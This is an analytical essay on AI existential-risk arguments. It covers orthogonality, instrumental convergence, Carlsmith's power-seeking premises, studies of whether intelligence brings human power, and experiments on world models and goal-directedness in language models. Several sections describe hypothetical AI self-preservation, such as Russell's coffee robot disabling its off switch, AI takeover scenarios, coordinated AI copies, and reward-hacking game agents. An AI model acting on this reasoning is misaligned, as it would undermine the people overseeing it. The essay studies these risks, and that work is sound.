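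Müller and Cannon also consider adding one of two assumptions to the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other. A general intelligence could not then find a better goal by reflecting, so the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. They object that those who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this assumption. The second is that a superintelligence might know what is right but have no motivation to do it. They accept that this is possible but ask whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous. An AI with no motivation at all might not be, but one that lacks only moral motivation could still pursue other goals.

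### The reply that all intelligence is instrumental

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do any thinking that people can. He also agrees that it would act on a revised goal, because a system's goal just is what it acts towards. He says it is an open question how often it would reflect on its final goals, and that this may depend on its design.

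His main disagreement is about goal revision. Suppose a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible considers whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its current standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would result in fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current goal. The machine would sometimes agree to switch, however. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if the machine adopts the new goal. In that case, switching would result in more paperclips.

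Müller and Cannon list thoughts that a superintelligent Go player could supposedly have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and others it supposedly could not, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find the line between the two arbitrary. Häggström replies that the machine could consider every thought on the list but might not accept them all. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the belief is false. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", it is also false that keeping a promise is better when no game depends on it.

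This answers the complaint about an arbitrary line, but it assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the machine's goals. Häggström admits that his reply fails if three things are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. If there were a 30% chance that they were, and a 10% risk of catastrophe otherwise, the overall risk would still be 7%, even if objective morality always protected people. But it might not protect them. Bostrom considered the possibility that only pleasure matters morally, in which case a moral superintelligence would have reason to turn human bodies into something that feels more pleasure.

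In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung questions whether the third condition would help even if most philosophers accepted it. The strong form of moral internalism he discusses holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some reason or motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45% favoured the opposite view. Dung argues that internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a professor of ethics is unmoved by her own conclusions, strong internalists say that she isn't really making moral judgements. They would say the same of a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then killed everybody, so strong internalism could be true without preventing the killing.

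### Whether reflecting on goals means revising them

In an online discussion of the paper, critics drew the same distinction between considering a moral claim and being motivated by it. The two philosophers replied that they interpret the orthogonality thesis to mean that an agent with an unrelated goal cannot even consider such a claim. They read too much into the thesis, which is about agents' final goals and doesn't limit what they can think about.

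They also answered that a purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited. In their view, a machine has to be highly general to threaten humanity, and a machine that general would no longer fit the orthogonality thesis. But they conceded, when a critic suggested that people revise only their intermediate goals, that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that some goal might have to stay fixed for an agent to judge anything at all. This concession supports much of the opposing case. They added that they had never denied that AI poses an existential risk, only claimed that this argument for it fails.

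An agent that can reflect on a goal won't necessarily revise it. A father can consider the argument that his money would do more good for strangers' children, find it hard to answer, and still favour his own. Also, much of what looks like a change of final goals is a change of means. A law student who switches to nursing, for example, may have wanted to help people all along.

Capable machines may sometimes revise their final goals, though. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow aim, Häggström answered that a machine that did so never had that aim in the first place. He later concedes that this answer is somewhat circular. His reasoning works for a machine with one clear goal that governs all its thinking, but a machine with many vague or conflicting aims might change a great deal as it tried to reconcile them. Häggström reports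 Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead to one of several stable goals, depending on where the machine started. Developers would then have to find out which starting points lead to good goals.

Reflection would protect people only if it happened before the machine did serious harm and led to goals that leave people safe. Müller and Cannon don't show that either is likely. They have found a real ambiguity, but their opponents can remove it by using "intelligence" to mean instrumental skill broad enough to cover the real world.

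Dung adds some evidence from how developers build AI. With reinforcement learning, they can train a program to maximise almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because this collects points. The skill and the target therefore vary separately in these systems. Dung leaves open whether this would hold for a system that could handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, or for systems trained in other ways.

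### Why many goals favour survival and resources

The orthogonality thesis allows harmless goals as well as harmful ones, so it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The argument therefore usually adds instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Omohundro and Bostrom list several: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing technology and acquiring resources.

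The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the reasoning with a robot that fetches coffee. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time if nobody interferes, but there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its overall chance of success is then 72%. If it can disable the switch without being noticed, its chance rises to 90%. The robot therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it doesn't value its own survival, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. A robot that delivers medicine or poison would have the same reason.

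The risk of being caught can outweigh the robot's reason to disable the switch. If the owner has a one-in-three chance of noticing the tampering and scrapping the robot, disabling the switch lowers the robot's chance of success to 60%. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about people, noting that few devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Whether an agent seeks power depends on its abilities and circumstances as well as its goals.

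Knowledge alone doesn't produce this behaviour. An accident investigator's report could contain all the robot's percentages, but it would not act to stop anyone from switching off the robot. A system also has to prefer coffee to no coffee and choose its actions accordingly. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* includes this requirement in its definition of an AI takeover attempt, under which the AI must choose a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it take over.

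Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", but he treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim about how AI systems will behave. He imagines a system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends electricity to only one town during storms. The system would be harmful, but it might never consider plans for acquiring more computing power or resisting its operators. He thinks training might produce such a system, because developers will penalise any attempts they see to gain power. He also thinks the balance would be delicate, because the system would have to overlook useful plans that it fully understands.

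He cites an OpenAI experiment as an early sign of convergence. Two teams of AI players competed in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, and although the reward depended only on who saw whom, they learned to take control of blocks and ramps. The result shows that systems can learn to value resources as means, but not how hard it is to train them not to, since the experimenters weren't trying to discourage this.

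Turner and his co-authors, among others, have tried to make the convergence claim mathematically precise. Their theorem about optimal policies compares how many goals favour each option. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, argues that such theorems face serious problems as support for the argument that AI will disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the convergence claim is at least partly true but may be of limited use for prediction. For example, a robot's owner could know that it has some reason to disable its off switch without knowing how strong that reason is compared with its other reasons.

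### An argument that avoids the word

Carlsmith says very little in his argument depends on the word "intelligence". When he calls a machine more intelligent than people, he means it is better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and he explicitly doesn't mean optimization power. His argument is about systems that meet three conditions.

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
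- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: the models it plans with represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained or kept power over people.

AlphaGo fails the third condition because its model covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request may still fail the second if it isn't using the plan to achieve anything. But several such systems can meet the conditions together. Carlsmith imagines one program that proposes company strategies, another that predicts their profits, a third that predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the chosen strategy into tasks. Together the programs are trying to make the company rich, though none of them is doing so alone.

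His full argument has six premises: (1) by 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) people will have strong incentives to build them; (3) it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage; (5) this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) the result will be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole argument about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate for the whole argument to above 10%.

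These figures are personal judgements, but the layout shows where a critic can disagree. Someone who expects machines to learn a great deal without becoming planners can reject the second premise. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, and he warns that people have a poor record of using the abilities humans use for a task to predict which ones a machine will need. He expects planners mainly because they would be useful, and he writes that he would find it a substantial comfort if other systems could do the same work.

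### Replacing the word in each step

The table treats the original argument the same way, adding instrumental convergence as a separate step and replacing "more intelligent than people" with four more specific phrases.

| Step | Predicts far better than people | Steers far better than people | Has goals | Has far more power than people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will build such machines | Plausible; needs a forecast | Needs a forecast of much more | Survives; simple game programs qualify | Assumes most of the conclusion |
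| The machines would be out of human control | Doesn't follow | Nearly true by definition | Doesn't follow | Nearly true by definition |
| They could have almost any final goal | Survives, but they might have none | Survives | Survives, but adds little | Survives in principle |
| Most final goals would give them reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown | Applies only if they have a goal | Survives for broad planners | Survives only if they can recognise and act on the reason | Applies only if they have a goal |

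Only defining intelligence as steering keeps the last three steps of the argument largely intact, and it does so by assuming a great deal in the first. A machine that steers better than all of humanity in nearly every situation will usually win a conflict in which people try to switch it off, so the claim that people couldn't control it mostly repeats the definition. The claim isn't quite true by definition, because a machine could be better in most situations and still lose that conflict. The machine might also aim at whatever its operators want, in which case there would be no conflict.

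Someone who uses the control view therefore can't cite rising test scores as evidence for the first step and then treat loss of control as an obvious consequence, unless the tests measure skill at steering real-world events against opposition. Answering exam questions better than any professor doesn't demonstrate that skill.

Reading "intelligent" as "has power" makes the argument circular. If machines have far more power than all the people in the world, people have already lost control, and the argument was supposed to explain how the machines got that power. The orthogonality thesis also becomes less useful, because whether someone gets power can depend on their goals. Although anyone might inherit a fortune, voters can refuse power to a candidate whose goals they dislike. Developers could likewise refuse power to a machine if they could tell what its goals were.

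On the cognitive view, the first step is about knowledge, which leaves a gap in the argument. A system could know more than every scientist alive and still only print forecasts, and its owner could switch it off. An argument that humans would lose control must also show that the system would have conflicting goals and enough access. The designers of Scientist AI hope to keep these properties separate from knowledge. Whether they can depends on what training produces and what operators connect to the resulting system, not on how intelligence is defined.

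## Whether intelligence brings power: evidence from people, societies and species

An AI system with great knowledge or skill could overpower people only if it could turn that ability into power. For about a century, researchers have studied how well intelligence predicts people's success, and some have made similar comparisons between nations and between species.

### The case that power comes from trust and technology

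In a May 2026 essay on intelligence and power, Patel considers a narrower definition of intelligence, skill at handling abstract concepts. He observes that the most powerful people aren't the best at this either; physicists, for example, don't run the world. He suspects that extreme power may be less closely related to this skill than to height. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy have misled people who write about AI, because these games were designed to reward strategic reasoning, while political power depends more on trust and accepted authority.

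Patel's example of ability without power is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died a pauper. But Britain had many people like Trevithick, and Patel thinks they helped it to build an empire. He expects AI to work similarly, with automated companies outcompeting other companies by ordinary commercial means. He accepts that a digital mind could have the skills and drives that make a politician successful, but he doesn't think that training AI systems to be good at tasks such as coding does much to give them power.

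Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that the important property is power, defined as the ability to change one's environment, and that people have gained most of their power from technology. People 30,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but couldn't cross an ocean in a day or warm the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and oppose treating it like a separate species. On this view, AI would mainly add to the power of the people who use it.

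*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the website LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. The objection has merit, because an AI system can help to design its successor, whereas electricity never helped to design a better power station.

Even if Patel, Narayanan and Kapoor are right about where power comes from, intelligence could still be important, because more intelligent people may be better at winning trust and inventing technology.

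### Income and leadership

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) presents a meta-analysis of studies that tested people's intelligence and later recorded how they had done in life. The table shows its results for education, occupation and income, along with figures Strenze collected from other researchers' reviews. A correlation of 0 would mean that intelligence doesn't help predict the outcome, and 1 would mean that it predicts it perfectly.

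| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence | Number of samples or studies |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.56 | 59 |
| Occupational status | 0.43 | 45 |
| Productivity of a group the person leads | 0.33 | 14 |
| Becoming a group's leader | 0.25 | 65 |
| Income | 0.20 | 31 |
| Popularity in a group | 0.10 | 38 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 | 5 |

The correlation between intelligence and income rises to 0.23 if Strenze includes only studies that tested people before the age of 19 and recorded their income after 29. Even then, differences in intelligence account for only about 5% of the variation in income (0.23 squared). Parents' income predicts a person's income about as well as intelligence does. Intelligence's correlation with income also rises with age, from close to zero for people in their early twenties, when many of the most able are still studying, to 0.31 for people in their late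 thirties.

Popularity and negotiation are at the bottom of the table. This supports Patel, because both seem closer than schoolwork to the skills that win cooperation. But the negotiation figure is uncertain because it comes from only 862 people.

Intelligence and success may be correlated partly because wealthy and educated parents help their children do well both in tests and at work. Colleges and employers may also select people by their test scores, so that a high score brings success whatever it measures. Strenze reports that intelligence still predicts success after researchers allow for parents' education, occupation and income, so family background can't be the whole explanation. For predictions about AI, the reason for the correlation matters as much as its size. An AI has no family background to help it, and a high test score won't put it in charge of a company unless somebody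 chooses to appoint it. Intelligence could directly benefit an AI only by making it better at solving problems.

Income is an imperfect measure of power, and wealth may be a better one because its owner can use it to pay for other people's work. Zagorsky (2007), in *Do you have to be smart to be rich?*, studied a large group of Americans born late in the baby boom. Each extra IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year after he controlled for other factors, but he found no statistically detectable relationship between IQ and wealth. A Macmillan textbook reports a simple correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and income in his data, for 7,403 people.

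Leadership is closer to what Patel has in mind. Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004), in *Intelligence and leadership*, combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for samples in which people varied less in ability than the general population does. Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests. Seeming intelligent may help people become leaders, or people may assume that their leaders are intelligent. If the first explanation is right, a leader's position depends partly on other people's opinions, as Patel would expect.

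Research by John Antonakis and colleagues on 379 mid-level leaders in private companies, whose average IQ was 111, suggested that a leader can be too intelligent to be fully effective (Fradera, 2017). One possible reason is that staff find it hard to follow someone who thinks very differently from them. An AI system that had to lead people might have the same problem, unless it was better at explaining itself.

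### Chief executives and politicians in Sweden

Most people in these studies had little power. Sweden has data on more powerful people, because for decades its army tested almost every man at 18. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer combined the army's records on 1.3 million men with official data on companies and incomes. About 26,000 of the men had been chief executives at some point between 2004 and 2010.

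The army tested each man's reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and understanding of technical problems. A psychologist also interviewed him and scored what economists call noncognitive ability, giving higher scores to men who seemed outgoing, persistent, emotionally stable and willing to take responsibility. The median chief executive of a large company (one with at least $1.3 billion in assets) ranked above 83% of the population in cognitive ability, 92% in noncognitive ability and 74% in height.

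Patel's comparison with height therefore doesn't hold for these executives. Adams and her co-authors also estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive. Noncognitive ability received 58% of the weight, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height helped a man about as much as an extra 0.9 IQ points. Patel was writing about extreme power, though, and a Swedish chief executive has far less power than a president.

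The results support his broader argument better. Large-company chief executives had slightly lower cognitive scores, on average, than doctors, lawyers and engineers. Only 17% of the chief executives were in the top 4% of the population. They differed most from the other professions in noncognitive ability, which includes traits such as persistence and initiative. Those traits are closer to goal-directedness than to knowledge, so they would not count as intelligence under the cognitive view.

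Adams and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't explain why some talented people never become chief executives. Science Norway reports that the researchers considered whether the most able people might not want the job, since it brings pressure and uncertainty as well as money. But about 18,000 men who were pursuing careers in management had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive, and about 3,610 of them ran smaller companies.

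People can also reach the top of a company through relatives. Founders and heirs who ran their family's company scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability, equivalent to about 7.5 IQ points, than chief executives of companies that no family controlled. But connections or early business experience may have made up for the lower scores.

The data cover only men in Sweden. The army also reported ability in nine broad bands, the highest of which contains about 4% of the population. All men in that band received the same score, so the study can't show whether exceptional ability brings any further advantage.

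In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) studied Sweden's municipal politicians and national legislators. They found that the municipal politicians were on average significantly smarter than the population, and better leaders. Economic theory gives a reason to expect politicians to be less able than average, because people who could earn a high salary elsewhere give up more by entering politics.

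The difference remained when Dal Bó and colleagues accounted for family background, in effect comparing politicians with their siblings. This is better evidence about ability than the income studies provide, because siblings share their parents' money, education and contacts. But the more able sibling may also be more ambitious, so the comparison doesn't show that ability alone is responsible. Most local councillors also have little power, and more corrupt elections might select for different qualities.

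### Why the most powerful people are rarely the most intelligent

Patel's observation about presidents and physicists is what one would expect if intelligence helps people to gain power but many other things help too. Suppose that ability and power both follow a bell curve. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average, then

expected ability = correlation × power

If the correlation between ability and power is 0.3, someone four standard deviations above average in power has an expected ability 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 118. About one person in nine has a higher IQ than that, but only about one in 32,000 has that much power. Around a tenth of the people at that level of power would have below-average ability.

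Conversely, a physicist four standard deviations above average in ability has an expected power only 1.2 standard deviations above average. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the most powerful people would not all be the most able, because someone four standard deviations above average in power would have less than one chance in five of being at least that far above average in ability.

With the same correlation of 0.3, a person's chance of becoming that powerful still depends heavily on intelligence.

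| IQ | Chance of being at least four standard deviations above average in power |
|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 1.4 million |
| 100 | 1 in 73,000 |
| 130 | 1 in 5,500 |

Someone with an IQ of 130 is about thirteen times as likely to reach this level as someone of average ability, although almost everyone with an IQ of 130 does not reach it. *Against intelligence* calls power "very unrelated" to intelligence, and a commenter discussing the post objected to the word "very". The objection is correct if the correlation is about 0.3.

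The Swedish data fit this calculation fairly well. The median large-company chief executive earned more than 99.9% of the population, which corresponds to 3.1 standard deviations above average. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.3 gives 0.93, so we would expect his ability to exceed that of 82% of the population. It actually exceeded that of 83%. The close match is partly luck, since Strenze's correlation of 0.23 would have given 76%.

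Power may not follow a bell curve. A country has only one president, however many able candidates it has, and the winner gets far more power than the runner-up even if they are almost equally able. The arithmetic also starts from the correlation and doesn't show how much of it comes from ability causing power. But it does show that a few examples of powerful people who aren't geniuses can't establish that intelligence is unimportant.

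### Nations

Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals, and he cites the economist Garett Jones. Jones and Joel Schneider found that one extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for an individual, while one extra point of average IQ is associated with about 6% higher income per person for a country.

Jones explains the gap partly by how workers depend on one another. Suppose a product needs twenty steps, each done by a different worker, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If every worker gets the step right 95% of the time, only 36% of the products work. If one worker improves to 99%, the figure rises to 37%, which would hardly justify a large pay rise. If all twenty improve, it rises to 82%. Jones also argues that more intelligent groups cooperate better. He compared experiments at different American universities in which students repeatedly chose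 between cooperating with a partner and taking advantage of them. Students cooperated more at universities with higher average entrance test scores.

In Patel's version of the argument, individual IQ correlates modestly with individual income, while national IQ correlates strongly with national outcomes. That comparison alone doesn't show that intelligence benefits other people. Luck makes individual incomes hard to predict, but averaging over millions of people cancels most of it, so correlations between national averages can be higher even if nobody benefits from other people's intelligence. Jones's comparison of 1% with 6% avoids this problem because it measures how much income changes with each IQ point, not how accurately IQ predicts income.

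The estimated effect of each IQ point depends on national scores, many of which are unreliable. The best-known collection, by Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen, had test results for 81 countries in its first edition and filled in another 104 by averaging the figures for neighbouring countries. Some results came from small or unusual groups. Jelte Wicherts and co-authors reviewed the studies of sub-Saharan Africa and arrived at an average of about 82, against Lynn and Vanhanen's figure of below 70. An error of that size would greatly change the estimate. International school tests use better samples and also show a relationship with economic growth, so the association probably doesn't come only from bad data.

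The direction of cause and effect is harder to establish. Richer countries can afford better schools, food and medicine, all of which may raise test scores. Average scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain. Political institutions also have large effects on prosperity that don't depend on ability. North and South Korea were a single country until 1945, and the South is now more than twenty times as rich per person.

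A country can also be prosperous without being powerful. Switzerland is richer per person than Russia but has much less influence over other countries. It also matters whether able people get into positions where their ability is useful. Britain's empire would have gained nothing from Trevithick's talent if he had been born a serf. Strenze suggests that countries that allocate talent more efficiently should grow faster.

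### Children, apes and culture

Humans have far more power than chimpanzees, and writers on AI risk often cite this as evidence that greater intelligence brings dominance. An experiment that Esther Herrmann and co-authors published in 2007 helps show which abilities might be responsible. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tests were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger, or using a stick to reach something. Others were about social skills, such as copying a demonstrated solution, following a gesture, or working out what somebody was trying to do.

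On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans got 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that. Herrmann and her co-authors concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from other people, and that children use these skills to learn everything else that people in their culture know.

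The comparison was somewhat unfair to the apes because the experimenters were human, so only the children were learning from their own species. The results also don't show that human adults and chimpanzees have equal abilities in the physical world, since most of the apes were older than the children, and the children would go on to learn arithmetic. But the experiment counts against the idea that people dominate chimpanzees simply because every human mental ability is greater from the start.

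Anthropologists such as Joseph Henrich explain human dominance by cumulative culture. Each generation learns what earlier generations discovered and adds a little, until the group has knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people had enough to eat. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern that the local people also ate, but they didn't know how to prepare it safely and grew weaker. Having human brains and a strong reason to solve the problem didn't give them the local knowledge they needed.

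This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people gained most of their power from knowledge and tools, with little change in the brain. Intelligence still matters, because chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate technology and have got no further than simple tools. Culture depends on mental abilities such as imitation, teaching and language, so a small advantage in the right ability may lead to an enormous difference in power, given enough people and time.

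Language models start with much of the knowledge that people took thousands of years to accumulate, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. They may still lack knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as how a good mechanic diagnoses an engine by its sound.

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, distinguishes the power of a species from the power of an individual in a modern society. An ambitious person gets power by rising within existing markets, governments and companies. This distinction explains how Patel's examples and the comparison with chimpanzees can both be sound. A chimpanzee can't rise within a human government, but millions of people can, and intelligence is only one of the qualities that determine which of them do.

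### How machines might differ from people

People vary little in intelligence compared with the difference there might one day be between people and machines, and this narrow range lowers the correlation between intelligence and power. Among professional basketball players, who are nearly all very tall, height is a poor guide to who scores most, but any of them would beat a team of eight-year-olds. In the earlier example, one extra standard deviation of ability brings 0.3 standard deviations of power on average. If people varied five times as much in ability, and each unit of ability brought the same gain, the correlation would be 0.84 instead of 0.3.

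But if the human pattern held for machines, an agent ten standard deviations more able than the average person would be only three standard deviations above average in expected power. About one person in 740 already has at least that much power, and a head of government has far more. This projection isn't a reliable forecast, because no IQ test has measured anyone so far above average and the relationship might become much steeper or level off. The human data therefore don't support confident claims in either direction about a machine whose ability is far outside the human range.

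Social skill is largely a mental ability. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* accepts that much of what people call charm is a kind of social intelligence. If "intelligence" includes persuading people, judging their motives and knowing when to make a concession, it probably correlates with power more strongly than scores on a written test do. This answers Patel's point about physicists, whose talent is for another subject, but not his point about training, since a system could become excellent at coding without becoming a good politician. Experiments on persuasion can directly test whether AI systems are acquiring social skills.

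A reader who replied to the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Patel's essay argues that humans would find it difficult to stop, or even detect, a group of AIs that combined social skill with scale. In the reader's account, people have to divide the work of a large project because one person understands physics, another understands politics and a third commands the workforce, and power goes to whoever can direct the others. One AI system might have both a physicist's knowledge and a politician's feel for people, and could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate towards the same goals.

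Patel's own claim that groups are more powerful than individuals is a reason to take this seriously. Copies can also exchange information much faster than employees can in meetings. But copies don't automatically share a goal. If a company tells one copy to increase sales and another to enforce the safety rules, they may work against each other, as two employees might. Copies may also share blind spots, so a thousand of them could all make a mistake that a thousand people would have noticed. Someone also has to pay for the computers they run on, and can limit what each copy is allowed to do.

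The strongest reason to apply the human evidence to AI is that AI systems, like human leaders, need other people. A president can't collect taxes alone, and an AI system currently can't mine copper, make its own chips or repair the power lines that supply its data centre. While that remains true, to gain power it has to persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people, who can sometimes refuse. Its owners may also give it money, accounts and authority that it would not have won for itself, just as an heir can take over a company without being the best candidate. If machines could do all the physical work too, they would no longer need anyone's cooperation. No human ruler has been in that position, so the data on presidents and chief executives can't show what would happen.

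## Experiments on knowledge, goals and influence in AI models

Knowledge, goals and social skills are hard to separate in people because everyone has some of each. With an AI model, researchers can test each separately, choose which goal to give the model, and inspect the numbers inside it.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

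They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

They then trained the network a little further on a different task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. Anyone who knows the law of gravity needs only a few examples to fill in the rest. Given 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the others badly. They repeated the test on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Newton's law multiplies the two masses and divides by the distance squared. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and three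 of the five didn't include distance. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. When the program was run on the answers of a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law all five times, so the test could be passed.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks trained on 20 million games chose a legal next move more than 99% of the time. When the researchers trained one further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network seemed to have kept the distinctions that mattered for its original task and blurred the others. It had still learned a lot about the board. After some extra training, a transformer that had learned from the games could tell which colour had more pieces 95.6% of the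 time, compared with 75.4% for one that hadn't.

They also ran a small test on three leading language models of 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to supply the missing forces. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to infer that Newton's law applied. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training data included a great deal of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models might do better.

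### Why the network missed Newton's law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of the map into 7,000 intervals and given each an arbitrary label, so nothing at the start of training indicated that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. When Liu and colleagues tried to read positions from the trained network's internal numbers, the best fit had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. With positions this imprecise, the network can't calculate the distance between two bodies, which it needs to calculate the force.

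They built a network that receives positions as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to its training data so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions it received and checked how accurately they could read two kinds of information from inside it.

| Past positions the network sees | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
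|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions, the network fits an ellipse, as Kepler did, but given only two it computes something very close to Newton's force. The network that fits ellipses predicts better over long periods because small errors affect it less, even though it has less accurate information about what causes the motion. Liu and colleagues speculate that the network that computes the force would cope better in situations unlike its training, where knowledge of causes should help.

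They chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Scientists looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how many positions to use or which quantity to look for inside the network. Reading the force from a network's internal numbers is also a weaker test than testing whether the network can use the force in a new task, as Vafa and colleagues did. But the experiment shows that their negative result depends partly on how they presented the data, so it doesn't reflect a general limit on what transformers can learn.

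### Maps inside a language model

In 2023 Li and co-authors reported that a network trained to predict Othello moves had developed an internal representation of the board, and that this representation affected its moves. This is compatible with the later Othello results, because a network can use information about the board to choose legal moves yet fail to use it for a new task.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a map inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a grid of squares in text form and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. The model chose a correct step 97% of the time on grids seven squares wide and 79% on grids fifteen squares wide. A wrong step could mean that the model wasn't pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken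 about where things were.

To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal numbers. The network identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly, and on average it located the goal and the model's own position to within two squares. The researchers then calculated the best steps on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from inaccurate knowledge rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

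Some of these matches are probably coincidences. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible steps are correct, so even a random step has a good chance of fitting a slightly wrong map. It is also unclear whether the model uses the map that the researchers found. Its steps did not change when they altered its internal numbers at a single layer, only when they altered all the layers at once. The world-model theorems also leave open whether a model uses such a map.

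The map became harder to read after the model had reasoned about what to do. The small network identified 75% of the squares before the reasoning and 60% after it, while a similar network's accuracy at predicting the model's next step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may discard details of its surroundings once it has chosen an action. If so, overseers who want to know how a model represents its situation should check before it finishes reasoning.

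### Measuring goal pursuit separately from ability

A model that builds a poor tower from toy blocks may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

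Suppose the task is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm. A model could average 17 cm if it used all its skill, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random picking divided by its possible gain, which is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. A less skilled model that averages 16 cm, the most it can achieve, scores 1 even though its towers are shorter.

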